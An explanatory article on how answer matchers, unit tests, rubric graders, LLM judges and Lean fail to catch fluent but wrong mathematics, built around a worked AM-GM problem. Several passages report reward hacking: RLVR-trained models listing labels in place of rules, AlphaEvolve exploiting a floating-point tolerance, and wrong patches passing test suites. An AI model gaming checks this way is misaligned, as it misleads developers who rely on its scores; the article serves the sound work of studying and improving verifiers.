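# How proof checkers, rubric graders and LLM judges fail against fluent but wrong mathematics

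## What a verifier does, and what it means for one to fail

In machine learning, a verifier is any program, model or person that decides whether a piece of mathematics earns credit. A teacher marking homework is a verifier, and so is a short script that compares a student's answer with the answer key. Developers of large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use verifiers to measure how well a model does mathematics and to train it to do better. Both uses rely on the verifier being right, but verifiers are sometimes wrong and can give full credit to a wrong argument that reads well.

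### The training loop

Training a model on mathematics requires marking so many solutions that a machine has to do it. If a developer uses batches of 500 problems and the model attempts each problem eight times, each update to the model requires marking 4,000 solutions. Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, call expert marking accurate but prohibitively labour-intensive, even though their benchmark had only 200 test problems.

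The standard method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. In reinforcement learning, a program acts and receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the program to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In RLVR, an automatic check computes the score. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, traces the term to the Tülu 3 training recipe and its popularity to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

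In each turn of the loop, the training program picks a problem. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several solutions, with enough randomness that they differ. The verifier scores each one, usually 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected. An algorithm then compares the scores and adjusts the policy's parameters, the numbers that determine what it writes, to make solutions like the higher-scored ones more likely.

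A widely used algorithm for the comparison is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It gives solution number i an "advantage" by the formula

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores + ε),

where r_i is the score of that solution and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Take four solutions, of which the verifier accepts two. The scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, so the accepted solutions get an advantage of about +1 and the rejected ones about −1. The update makes every word of an accepted solution a little more probable in its context. A bad step inside an accepted solution therefore gets the same push as the good steps around it. If the verifier accepts all four solutions, or rejects all four, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem.

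*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop with its two usual restraints: a cap on how far one update can move the policy, and a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. These restraints slow the policy's change, but only the scores carry information about which solutions are correct. Gupta and Joshi conclude that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts.

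Much of RLVR's appeal is that it avoids a weakness of the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that method, people compare answers and developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer. The second model makes mistakes, and a policy can learn to exploit them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) credits RLVR with the "absence of reward model error", because a fixed program does the checking. It notes a single exception, which is that the model may find solutions that pass the check without being correct. This large exception is called reward hacking, which means raising the verifier's score without doing what the score was meant to measure. It requires no intent to cheat. Random sampling produces a few solutions that earn undeserved credit, and the update makes such solutions more likely, so the next round of sampling produces more of them.

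### A problem with one right answer and two bad solutions

A typical competition training problem is to find the largest value of xy(72 − 3x − 4y) for positive x and y with 3x + 4y below 72. The answer is 1152.

The proof uses the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means (AM-GM). For positive numbers a, b and c, (a + b + c)/3 is at least the cube root of abc, with equality exactly when a = b = c. Here a = 3x, b = 4y and c = 72 − 3x − 4y, which are all positive and add up to 72. Their mean is therefore 24, and AM-GM gives abc ≤ 24³ = 13,824. The expression in the problem is abc/12, so it is at most 13,824/12 = 1152. It equals 1152 at x = 8 and y = 6, where a, b and c are all 24. A complete proof needs both the bound and a point that attains it.

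Now suppose that a language model hands in this (solution A):

> Set a = 3x, b = 4y and c = 72 − 3x − 4y, so that a + b + c = 72 and the expression equals abc/12. By symmetry the three factors are equal at the maximum. Each is therefore 24, and the maximum value is 24³/12 = 1152.

On another attempt it hands in this (solution B):

> By symmetry, x = y at the maximum. The expression becomes x²(72 − 7x), whose derivative 144x − 21x² vanishes at x = 48/7. The maximum value is therefore 55296/49 ≈ 1128.5.

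Solution B's calculus is correct, but the solution is wrong because the problem is not symmetric in x and y. The expression equals 1152 at (8, 6) and 1056 at (6, 8). Solution B finds the largest value among the points where x equals y and presents it as the largest value anywhere. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a benchmark for advanced proofs, lists this kind of error as an "unjustified assumption", a condition the model adds that the problem never gave, usually to simplify the proof. Its example is a proof that assumes a certain space is finite-dimensional when nothing in the problem says so.

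Solution A is harder to fault, because here the symmetry is real. Shuffling a, b and c changes neither the product abc nor the condition a + b + c = 72. But this shows only that shuffling a best point gives another best point, not that a best point has equal coordinates. If we replace the product with a² + b² + c², for non-negative a, b and c that add up to 72, the problem is just as symmetric, but the sentence "by symmetry the three are equal at the maximum" would give 3 × 24² = 1728, which is the smallest possible value. The largest is 72² = 5184, at (72, 0, 0) and its two rearrangements, none of which has equal coordinates.

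The optimisation literature explicitly warns against assuming that a symmetric point is the best one. *Exploiting symmetries and progressive refinement for apodized pupil Lyot coronagraph design* (2020), a paper on telescope optics, notes that a symmetric point may be only a local optimum or a saddle point, a maximum in some directions and a minimum in others. Professionals have made this mistake too. *Metric Rarity and the Emergence of Symmetry in G-Invariant Potential Surfaces* (2026) cites the Kelvin conjecture, about how to divide space into cells of equal volume with the least surface area, which stood for over a century until the less symmetric Weaire–Phelan structure refuted it.

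Solution A could be completed by showing that the best point exists and is unique. *Symmetries in polynomial optimization* (2023) explains that if a symmetric problem has only one best point, that point must itself be symmetric, since shuffling its coordinates has to give the same point back. A best point exists because the product is positive inside the region and falls to zero at its edges. It is unique because the logarithm of the product, log a + log b + log c, is strictly concave, so the midpoint between two best points would be better than both, which is impossible. Adding this argument would take two or three sentences and make solution A a proof. Solution A instead relies on a phrase that produces a wrong answer in solution B.

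### False positives and false negatives

A verifier produces a false positive when it accepts a wrong answer or an invalid proof, and a false negative when it rejects a correct answer or a valid proof. Gupta and Joshi write r* for the reward the designer intends and r̃ for the reward the verifier gives. The false-positive rate is the probability that r̃ = 1 when r* = 0, and the false-negative rate is the probability that r̃ = 0 when r* = 1. The false-positive rate is thus a share of the wrong solutions, not of the accepted ones. On hard problems, where nearly every attempt fails, many of the solutions a verifier accepts may be wrong even if its false-positive rate is low.

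Whether a verifier has made a mistake depends on r*, which somebody has to choose. If r* means "the final answer is correct", then solution A deserves its point, a verifier that accepts it is right, and a strict reader who rejects it has committed a false negative. If r* means "the argument is valid", the acceptance is a false positive and the strict reader is right. Solution B fails by either standard. Gupta and Joshi likewise count a correct answer reached through flawed steps as a false positive if the reward should reflect valid reasoning.

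Judging by the answer alone is defensible when only the answer matters, but in training it also reinforces bad reasoning that reaches the right answer. Suppose a group of four samples for the example problem contains the AM-GM proof, solution A, solution B and another wrong attempt. An answer-based verifier gives them 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the update strengthens solution A exactly as much as the real proof. This also strengthens the habit of writing "by symmetry" in place of a reason, which may produce something like solution B on the next problem.

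Sheng and colleagues built their benchmark to measure the gap between the two standards. They recast inequality proofs as questions with short answers, such as the best constant in a bound, which is the form of the example problem. They then scored solutions from 29 language models twice, once on the answer alone and once on both the answer and the soundness of the steps. To check the steps, they used a separate LLM judge for each of four common flaws. One flaw is the logical gap, as when a model states an optimal bound without deriving it; solution A has one. Another is the "toy case", a general conclusion drawn from particular instances, and solution B comes close to that when it examines only the points with x = y. Scores were much lower under the stricter standard. Those models are long out of date, and the step scores include any mistakes the judges made, although the team did compare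 the judges with human labels. The distinction still matters, because an "accuracy" figure for a mathematical model means little unless the reader knows which standard was used.

False negatives also harm training. If a correct solution ends with "2⁷ × 9" and the verifier compares that answer character by character with "1152", it rejects the solution, and the training update makes the policy less likely to produce it.

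Much of the damage a faulty verifier does in training depends on whether its false positives are random or exploitable. Random ones give the policy no pattern to learn, while exploitable ones depend on something in the solution, such as a phrase or a format, that the policy can learn to produce. These exploitable errors are what make reward hacking possible.

### Five kinds of verifier

**Answer matching** checks only the final answer. A program extracts it, puts it into a standard form and compares it with a reference answer, using text rules, numerical tolerance or computer algebra. This method accepts solution A, rejects solution B, and would accept the number 1152 with no argument at all.

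**Unit tests** run a program on test inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones, and **numerical checks** evaluate both sides of a formula or bound at chosen points. Checking (8, 6) refutes solution B, because 1152 is larger than 1128.5. But no number of sampled points can establish solution A's bound, because the check doesn't cover untested inputs or examine the reasoning.

**LLM judges** are language models that receive the problem and the solution, often with a reference solution, and return a verdict or a score. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes the simplest version, in which a developer prompts the judge for a yes or a no, so a response that meets some requirements and fails others gets a single label. (A process reward model is similar but is trained to score each step separately.) Unlike answer matching, an LLM judge reads the whole argument, but nothing in the procedure guarantees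 that its verdict depends on whether each line follows from the one before. To reject solution A, the judge has to notice that sentences are missing. Chen and colleagues add that judges' verdicts shift with the wording of the prompt and with formatting tricks, and that judges may share the biases of the models they grade.

**Rubric graders** score a response against a list of criteria that carry points. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), each criterion has a positive or negative weight, a judge marks it 1 or 0, and the reward is the weighted sum of the marks. A rubric for the example problem might give 2 points for the substitution, 3 for a justified upper bound, 1 for finding where the factors are equal and 1 for the answer. Solution A would get 4 of the 7 points. *Soft-SVeRL* argues for this kind of partial credit because a policy can learn something from a response that gets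 part of the way. A rubric grader ignores anything the list leaves out, so an error that no criterion mentions doesn't affect the score.

**Formal checkers** take a theorem and a proof written in a formal language and check that every inference follows from explicit rules. A step can't be justified "by symmetry" until somebody proves that the symmetry holds and that it implies the claim. The checker works only from somebody's translation of the problem, never from the original English.

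### Lean, its kernel and Mathlib

The most important formal checker here is Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. A user states a theorem in Lean's language and then writes a proof, mostly as a series of commands called tactics ("simplify this", "apply that lemma"). According to Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Lean runs these commands to build a proof object, which is a complete derivation in the system's underlying logic, and passes it to a small component called the kernel, which checks it. However elaborate the tactics are, a faulty derivation should still fail at the kernel. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare the proof object to a certificate in cryptography, which is short and which a machine can check efficiently however hard it was to find. A reader who distrusts Lean can export the proof object and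 run an independent checker on it. Most proofs draw on Mathlib, a library that Lean's users have built together and that includes AM-GM, rather than starting from bare logic. The Lean community's *Mathlib statistics* count 107,386 definitions and 220,675 theorems from 588 contributors.

No mathematician can personally check every result that new work rests on. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck", and Lean eases it. Lean is attractive for training because it should never accept solution B. Since (8, 6) is a counterexample, there is no valid proof that 1128.5 is an upper bound. Lean would also reject solution A until its author filled the gap.

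Lean's guarantee covers only the formal statement. To put the example problem into Lean, somebody has to write that for all positive real x and y with 3x + 4y < 72 the expression is at most 1152, and also that some such pair attains this value. Without the second half, a theorem with 5000 in place of 1152 would also pass, though it would not answer the question. The match in meaning between the formal statement and the informal problem is called fidelity, and Lean's kernel cannot check it. In Chen and colleagues' method, the policy proposes an answer to each problem by majority vote among its own samples, and the answer earns a reward only if its translation into Lean is faithful and passes Lean's check.

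### Why fluency matters

Graders treat polish as a sign of care, which is reasonable for human work. A student who defines the variables, announces each step and differentiates correctly has probably thought about the problem, and confusion tends to show on the page. A marker with forty scripts to grade slows down where the writing falters. Professional mathematicians use shortcuts too, and according to the Simons Foundation they tend to rely on papers by people they know or from journals they trust.

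In a textbook, "hence" or "by symmetry" is usually shorthand for an argument that the author could supply on request. Language models learn from enormous amounts of finished mathematical prose, and they reproduce such phrases whether or not the underlying step holds. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a large study of proofs written by language models, instructed graders to fault any step that a proof marks as trivial or obvious without justification, and to assume that the model does not know how to derive it. The rule is harsh, and it must sometimes penalize a model that could have filled the gap. It still seems the right default, because graders can't tell from the proof whether the model could have done so, and the models had been told not to skip steps.

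Koren (2026), in *Theorist Toolbox*, calls the typical failure of machine mathematics "fluent, plausible, and wrong". As a small demonstration, Koren gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 one open problem in economic theory under three arrangements. In the first, the model wrote a single careful proof that nobody checked. In the second, another model tried to refute what the first proposed. In the third, a team of AI agents worked under a reviewer that could reject their results. The single-pass proof looked the most finished, though it had been checked the least. The team's output looked the roughest because everything unproved was flagged. One problem run by one operator is not enough to show how often polish misleads. Worryingly, the single pass followed a style guide that banned phrases like "clearly" and required every intermediate step, and Koren observes that the discipline that makes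 prose airtight also makes an unsound result look airtight.

So telling a model to write more rigorously is a doubtful remedy. If Solution A's "by symmetry" were replaced with three lines of confident but wrong algebra, the solution would look more careful and prove no more. Training can make this worse. If a judge scores polished writing even slightly higher, training rewards polish, which the model can produce on every problem, including the ones it cannot solve.

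## Answer matching and unit tests: checks that never read the argument

Polished writing has no effect on answer matchers or unit tests, which don't evaluate it. Gupta and Joshi found that matchers err mostly by rejecting right answers, while test suites err mostly by accepting wrong programs.

### Finding and comparing the answer

An answer matcher has to find the answer before it can check it. Developers usually instruct the model to put its answer in a box, using a command from the typesetting language LaTeX, and the program copies the contents. If there is no box, the program may take the last number in the text. For solution A, that rule would return 1152. But if solution A had ended by noting that the maximum occurs at x = 8 and y = 6, the rule would have returned 6. According to Gupta and Joshi, the extraction method alone can shift a model's score on MATH, a collection of competition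 problems, by up to 10 points.

The next step is normalisation, which removes differences that carry no meaning, such as spaces, dollar signs and alternative commands for the same fraction. Some cases are ambiguous. For example, the comma in "1,152" may separate thousands or the coordinates of the point (1, 152).

Then the program compares the cleaned-up answer with the key. A simple matcher checks whether the strings are identical. A more elaborate one then checks whether the numbers agree within a tolerance, and finally whether a computer algebra system can simplify the difference between the expressions to zero.

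Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured how well three widely used matchers do this. They took problems from four training datasets, collected answers from a DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to decide which answers agreed with the key. GPT-4o's decisions closely matched those of human annotators on 1,000 examples. Precision, the share of accepted answers that were right, was at least 0.99 for every matcher on every dataset. Recall, the share of right answers that the matcher accepted, was lower. It averaged 0.86 for the matcher in the VERL training software (which mostly compares strings), 0.92 for one from the Qwen team and 0.93 for one from Hugging Face, so on average the matchers gave no credit to between 7% and 14% of right answers.

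The matcher rejected some correct answers because they were written differently from the key. One problem asked for an angle, and the matcher rejected 45° because the key had π/4. Another asked how many points the diagonals of a polygon cross at, and the matcher rejected n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 because the key had the binomial symbol for "n choose 4". Recall was worse on harder datasets and for stronger models, which solve more of the problems whose answers are complicated to write down. On general science questions, recall fell to between 0.35 and 0.58.

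Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, audited matchers without asking anyone to judge the answers. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers using rules that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a space or writing a fraction in another standard form. Any matcher that rejects one of these rewrites is wrong. Across four matcher configurations, acceptance rates ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. Two of the configurations were different settings of the same Hugging Face library, and they disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites.

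Xin found that whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures under the library's default setting. Earlier work had blamed such failures on the difficulty of parsing LaTeX. With the default setting, the library could accept an expression and then reject the same expression with a full stop after it. Another matcher crashed on 12.7% of the rewrites and gave no verdict on them. These percentages don't estimate how often a matcher fails in practice, since models don't produce all the variants equally often. They do show that a benchmark score can depend heavily on a setting that, Xin notes, researchers almost never report.

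False positives on the final answer are rarer, but Xin documented a clear one. Besides harmless rewrites, the audit included wrong answers that were off by one. Three of the matchers rejected all of these. The fourth, a reference design that compares answers as strings, then as numbers, then algebraically, rejected them all when the right answer was below 10,000 and accepted them all when it was 10,000 or larger. It compares numbers with a relative tolerance of one part in 10,000, which allows a difference of 1 once the answer reaches 10,000. This matcher would correctly reject 1153 as the answer to the example problem, but if the problem had asked for the largest value of the product abc, which is 13,824, it would accept 13,825.

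Xin reports an overall acceptance rate of 16.0% for these wrong answers, but that rate depends mostly on how many large answers the test set contained. The flaw has no effect on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a common benchmark whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. It matters more for counting problems, where answers can be large and miscounting by one is a classic mistake. The flaw would be hard for a policy to exploit, because the policy's answer would have to be within 0.01% of the right one.

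If the answer key is wrong, even a perfect matcher rejects the right answer and accepts the wrong one. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, and found 16 whose reference answer was incorrect or physically impossible.

### Right answers from invalid arguments

The high precision that Huang and colleagues measured applies only to the final answer. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) built flawed solutions that kept the correct final answer. They shuffled the steps of correct solutions, deleted an essential step, or had a language model write a circular argument for the same answer. An answer matcher would give all of these solutions full credit.

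Models also produce such solutions on their own. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with rewards based only on the final answer. Four annotators then examined solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, and the team sorted 131 faults into six types. The most common, with 34 cases, was applying an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. In 22 cases a bad method gave the right number by coincidence, much as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4. In 21 the model tried a few cases and stated a general rule, and in 15 it made an error that did not affect the final answer, such as finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asked only for |x|.

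Solution A belongs with the 18 cases of unverified assumptions. The team gives the example of a solver who assumes that the triangle of largest area is equilateral, which happens to be true in that problem.

The remaining 21 cases are what Mang and colleagues call miracle steps, in which the right expression appears with no derivation. In one, the problem was to find every pair of functions f and g that satisfies an equation for all positive whole numbers n. The model guessed two pairs, and both failed. It then wrote down the right answer, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, without saying where this came from. It checked the pair only for n = 1, and in arguing that no other pair works, it confused applying f twice with squaring.

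One explanation is that the model already knew the answer and didn't use the working to reach it. To test this, the team made the model answer without any working and collected its 64 most likely answers to each problem. The right answer was among them for 33% to 73% of the problems, depending on the benchmark. The figure was 83% for problems on which the model had produced miracle steps, compared with 63% for problems with other kinds of faulty solution. Mang and colleagues think the model had probably memorised some answers from its training text. That is plausible, though 64 guesses is a lot and, as they acknowledge, the link is only a correlation. As a remedy, they propose rewarding the model for meeting a rubric written for each problem.

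People also reach correct answers by luck. *RealMath-Eval*, a 2026 study of how language models grade students' work, includes a student who derived the wrong function and then found its minimum on the interval from −π/4 to π/4. The correct function happens to have the same minimum there, −1/2. The study could report this because a marker read the student's working, which an answer matcher would not do.

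A common score called pass@N counts a problem as solved if any of N attempts has the right answer, so each extra attempt adds another chance to be right by accident. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, found that pass@N was more vulnerable to such accidents than other measures, and that sampling more solutions and picking the best did not remove them. When Mang and colleagues tested their small model on AIME problems, the share of problems with a right answer kept rising as N grew, while the share with a solution that was also sound seemed to level off at around 64 attempts.

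### How many right answers have bad arguments

The estimates are shares of right answers, unlike the false-positive rate, and they vary widely. Some of the worst come from models that are now long out of date. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites a manual analysis by Mahdavi and colleagues of solutions to 455 problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad. When the final answer was right, the full solution was correct only 12.5% of the time for OpenAI's o1 and 0% of the time for DeepSeek R1.

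*The Open Proof Corpus* used a similar method on 112 problems from MathArena, a benchmark of recent competition questions that have final answers. The team kept only solutions with the right answer and had former olympiad contestants and finalists in national selections grade the arguments. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its final-answer accuracy when a valid proof was required, and OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30%. The two models had scored about the same on final answers alone, so answer matching would have missed a large difference between them. The team also analysed more than 1,700 incorrect solutions from across the corpus. Models admitted that they could not solve the problem in only 114 of them, and o3 wrote all but five of those.

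How often a correct answer comes from faulty reasoning also depends on the choice of problems. Mang and colleagues assembled 32 questions on which every correct answer from their small model had relied on bad reasoning, and gave them to leading models of 2025. GPT-5 answered 29 correctly, 4 of them with faulty reasoning. o4-mini answered 25 correctly, 12 of them with faulty reasoning. These rates would be lower on an ordinary exam, because the questions were chosen for being easy to get right for the wrong reason.

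Small models still often reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and found flawed reasoning behind 44% to 63% of their correct answers. Reasoning was classed as flawed using a cut-off on an automatic score, so a different cut-off would give different percentages.

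Stronger models make fewer errors in solutions that reach the right answer. Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 solutions to physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used physicists, a debate between language models and a final human adjudication to locate the first false step, if any, in each solution. Of the 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 (about 16%) contained an error. These were physics questions, not mathematics. Any false statement counted as an error, whether or not the answer depended on it, so the share of arguments that fail must be smaller, perhaps much smaller. The labels are also uncertain, because the physicists and the models agreed on whether a solution contained an error only 79.3% of the time.

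The results of these studies differ partly because the studies define errors differently. Yeadon and colleagues did not count a plausible claim as an error just because it lacked justification. By that standard solution A contains no error, since the three factors are equal at the maximum. The graders of *The Open Proof Corpus* would have failed it. Better models probably explain some of the improvement too. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* found a smaller gap between right answers and right reasoning in the best and largest models. But even a small share of bad arguments is a problem for anyone using an answer matcher, because it cannot identify which arguments are bad.

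### Testing a claim at finitely many points

When there is no answer key, a program can sometimes test the answer directly. In the example problem, it can test a claimed maximum M by picking points (x, y) in the allowed region, evaluating xy(72 − 3x − 4y) at each, and rejecting M if any value exceeds it. Unit tests similarly check a program on a sample of its inputs.

Solution B's claim of 55296/49, or about 1128.5, is false, and it is possible to work out how likely a random test is to notice. Write the three factors as 24(1 + p), 24(1 + q) and 24(1 − p − q), so that p and q measure how far a point is from the true maximum. Multiplying out, the expression equals 1152 times

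1 − (p² + pq + q²) − pq(p + q).

Solution B's value is exactly 48/49 of 1152, so a point contradicts it when the quantity above exceeds 48/49. The last term is tiny near the maximum, and dropping it leaves the condition p² + pq + q² < 1/49, which describes an ellipse with area 2π/(49√3), or about 0.074. The allowed region is a triangle with area 4.5 in the same coordinates, so the ellipse covers about 1.65% of it. Restoring the dropped term doesn't change that figure at this precision.

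So a test at one random point misses the error with probability 0.9835. Twenty independent tests all miss it with probability 0.9835²⁰, or about 72%, and 200 all miss it with probability about 3.6%. A developer who ran 20 random tests would probably conclude that solution B was correct.

False claims closer to the truth are harder to catch. The share of the region that contradicts the claim is roughly 0.81 times the relative shortfall, so it shrinks in proportion to the error. For a claimed maximum of 1150, that share is about 0.14%, and a test of 200 random points would miss the error about 76% of the time.

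Better-chosen points help a great deal. The region contains 193 points with whole-number coordinates, and a program could try them all. Three of them, (7, 6), (8, 6) and (9, 6), contradict solution B. This works partly by luck, because the true maximum is at a whole-number point. A more reliable test would start anywhere in the region and repeatedly move uphill. Because the expression has a single peak, this search would get arbitrarily close to the maximum of 1152 and refute solution B every time. For an expression with many peaks, the search could stop at one that isn't the highest.

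Testing points this way cannot refute a claimed maximum of 2000, because the expression never exceeds 1152. As in the Lean version of the problem, the program must also require a point where the expression equals the claimed value. No such point exists for 2000, but one does for solution B, because the expression equals 55296/49 at x = y = 48/7. A test suite that required such a point and also tried 20 random points would still pass solution B about 72% of the time.

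### Wrong programs that pass their tests

Programmers have measured this weakness more thoroughly than mathematicians, because they can add tests and count how many accepted programs then fail. Gupta and Joshi collect several such measurements. HumanEval is a set of short Python exercises, each with a handful of tests. When Liu and colleagues expanded its tests 80-fold in 2023, the largest drop in models' pass rates was between 19.3% and 28.9%, depending on how many attempts the score allowed. The new tests found errors in the same programs by trying inputs that the old ones had left out.

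A study by Zhang (2026) of MBPP, another collection of basic Python problems, shows why such figures need care. The original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that an extended suite rejected. When Zhang inspected these programs, only about half were wrong. The extended suite had apparently wrongly rejected the rest. Reference solutions can mislead in the same way as answer keys, and about 11% of HumanEval's were wrong.

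Larger programs have more places where tests can miss an error. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports, a model patches existing code, and the patch counts as correct if it passes the project's tests. For a sample of these tasks, Rajan (2026) used a program to try to produce patches that were known to be incorrect but still passed. It succeeded on 18.4% of the tasks with one attempt and on 28.5% when it could revise its attempts. On R2E-Gym, a similar collection of training tasks, it succeeded on at least 25.0%.

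The 28.5% is the share of tasks where an attacker can get a wrong patch past the tests, not the share of accepted patches that are wrong. An honest model might rarely write such a patch. For training, though, the 28.5% is the more worrying figure, because the policy gets many attempts at each task and earns a reward whenever one passes.

The obvious remedy is to have a language model write more tests. When Rajan tried this, 61.9% of the new tests were defective because they rejected the reference patch, the known good solution. Such tests block good patches along with bad ones. Running every new test against the reference patch exposes this fault immediately. Gupta and Joshi report that a repair procedure that ran its candidates in an isolated environment fixed 9 of 11 exploitable tasks for $3.60. A test that accepts the reference patch can still be unfair, since it may require some detail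 of that patch that the task doesn't specify.

### Loopholes in numerical evaluators

In mathematical research, a test is often an evaluator, a program that scores proposed constructions. A search system proposes thousands of constructions and keeps those that score well. This favours any construction the evaluator overrates, so loopholes can appear even without retraining the model.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner encountered this problem in 2025 when they applied AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs, to a large collection of mathematical problems. One problem asked for a polygon in which every vertex has four other vertices at the same distance from it. Computers store most real numbers approximately, so the evaluator accepted distances that agreed to high precision, without checking that they were exactly equal. AlphaEvolve placed many of the points almost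 on top of one another, which made their distances from a faraway point nearly equal. The evaluator accepted these distances as equal because it did not check that the points were meaningfully separate.

Exact arithmetic closes this kind of loophole where it is practical. Another option is interval arithmetic, in which the computer tracks a range guaranteed to contain each true value. The evaluator then scores the construction by the worst case in that range. Both methods take more work than a quick numerical check, and the mathematician has to anticipate what the search might do.

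A solution can reach the right number by a method the problem doesn't permit. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) therefore uses a compliance checker alongside its numerical one, and counts the solutions that match numerically but use forbidden operations. For example, if a problem asks for a formula for an integral, a program that adds up thousands of thin strips may agree with the true value to many decimal places without containing any formula. The numerical test examines only the value, so the developer has to write a separate test for the form of the answer.

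A study of inductive logic by Helff and colleagues (2026), which Gupta and Joshi also describe, shows the same gap in a setting with no rounding. In each task, the model received labeled examples and had to give a general rule that explained the labels. The checker applied the proposed rule to the examples and compared the results with the true labels. Models trained with RLVR learned to skip the rule and list the labels instead, in effect "example 1 is positive, example 2 is negative". One model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

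Every label on such a list is correct, but the list is useless for any other example. The checker never tested the rule on new examples. Helff and colleagues closed the loophole with a verifier based on isomorphic tasks, which have the same logical structure as the original. A genuine rule still works on such a task, unlike a list tied to particular examples.

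## How LLM judges grade proofs, and how often they pass wrong ones

Unlike answer matchers and test suites, an LLM judge can in principle tell solution A from a real proof. It can also grade proofs of theorems that have no final answer to compare, and nobody has to translate the proofs into Lean first.

### What a judge receives and returns

An LLM judge receives the problem, the candidate proof and instructions, and may also receive a reference proof, a marking scheme or both. It returns a verdict or score, often with a list of the errors it found.

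The judge instructions in *AdvancedMathBench* are typical. The judge must accept any valid method, even one that differs from the reference proof, and treat a claim as correct only if the proof justifies it. It must return an assessment, a list of specific errors and the number of the first faulty step. A judge that followed these instructions would identify solution A's second sentence as the first faulty step.

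Developers also choose how strict the judge should be and how many verdicts to collect. *TCS-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for research in theoretical computer science, gives its judge a reference proof and instructs it to tolerate the small omissions common in academic papers but reject critical gaps. The benchmark queries a cheap model, Gemini 3.1 Flash, four times and passes a proof if at least three verdicts are positive. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), which covers the same field, runs GPT-5.5 three separate times on the statement and proof, without a reference proof, and requires two passing verdicts.

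Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* that a reference proof helps LLM judges a great deal. They took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) and planted errors that should cost a known number of points out of seven. This gave them 48 flawed or intact solutions with human grades. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements most and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Two human graders reached 0.76. No model reached 0.70 with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and the best model reached 0.53 without them. The drop makes sense, because a judge without a reference has to work out the problem for itself. Some small models did worse with the extra material, apparently because they could not follow it.

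Most of the grading errors were scores that were too high. Even with the reference and the marking scheme, Gemini 3 Pro overscored by 1.38 points on average and Kimi-K2.5 by 2.15, though DeepSeek-V4-Flash underscored by 0.62. Forty-eight solutions to six problems is a small sample, and planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones models make on their own.

*Proof or Bluff?*, which Petrov and colleagues published in the spring of 2025, was one of the earliest tests of LLM judges on full proofs, and it used the same six olympiad problems. Human graders gave most of the models tested less than 5% of the available points. The team also tried two language models as graders, and these inflated the scores by a factor of up to 20. Both the solvers and the graders are now obsolete, but later LLM judges have also tended to score proofs too high.

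### QEDBench

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with human experts on a much larger scale. Its 272 proof problems are at advanced undergraduate and early graduate level and cover ten subjects, from complex analysis to graph theory. Five models attempted them: OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro and o3-deep-research, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro and DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Forty-eight experts, all with at least some doctoral training, spent more than 1,000 hours grading the proofs, each within their own field. Seven models graded the same proofs.

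Experts and judges chose from the same six scores: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1. A proof earns 0.9 if its logic is right but it leaves out an edge case or explains a fine point too briefly. It earns 0.75 if it contains a small but real error. Gonzalez and colleagues count 0.9 or more as a pass, so a proof with even a small real error should fail.

The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%. Of the proofs that the experts rejected, Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%, DeepSeek-V3 passed 39.6%, and GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest judge in the study, passed 38.0%. These last three figures are false-positive rates as Gupta and Joshi use the term.

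A judge can match the experts' pass rate without agreeing with them on individual proofs. DeepSeek-V3 came closest to the experts' rate, passing 72.2% of the proofs, but it also rejected 12.3% of the proofs that the experts passed, more than any other judge. In a batch of 1,000 proofs, it would reject about 83 good ones and pass about 128 bad ones. These errors largely cancel out in the overall pass rate.

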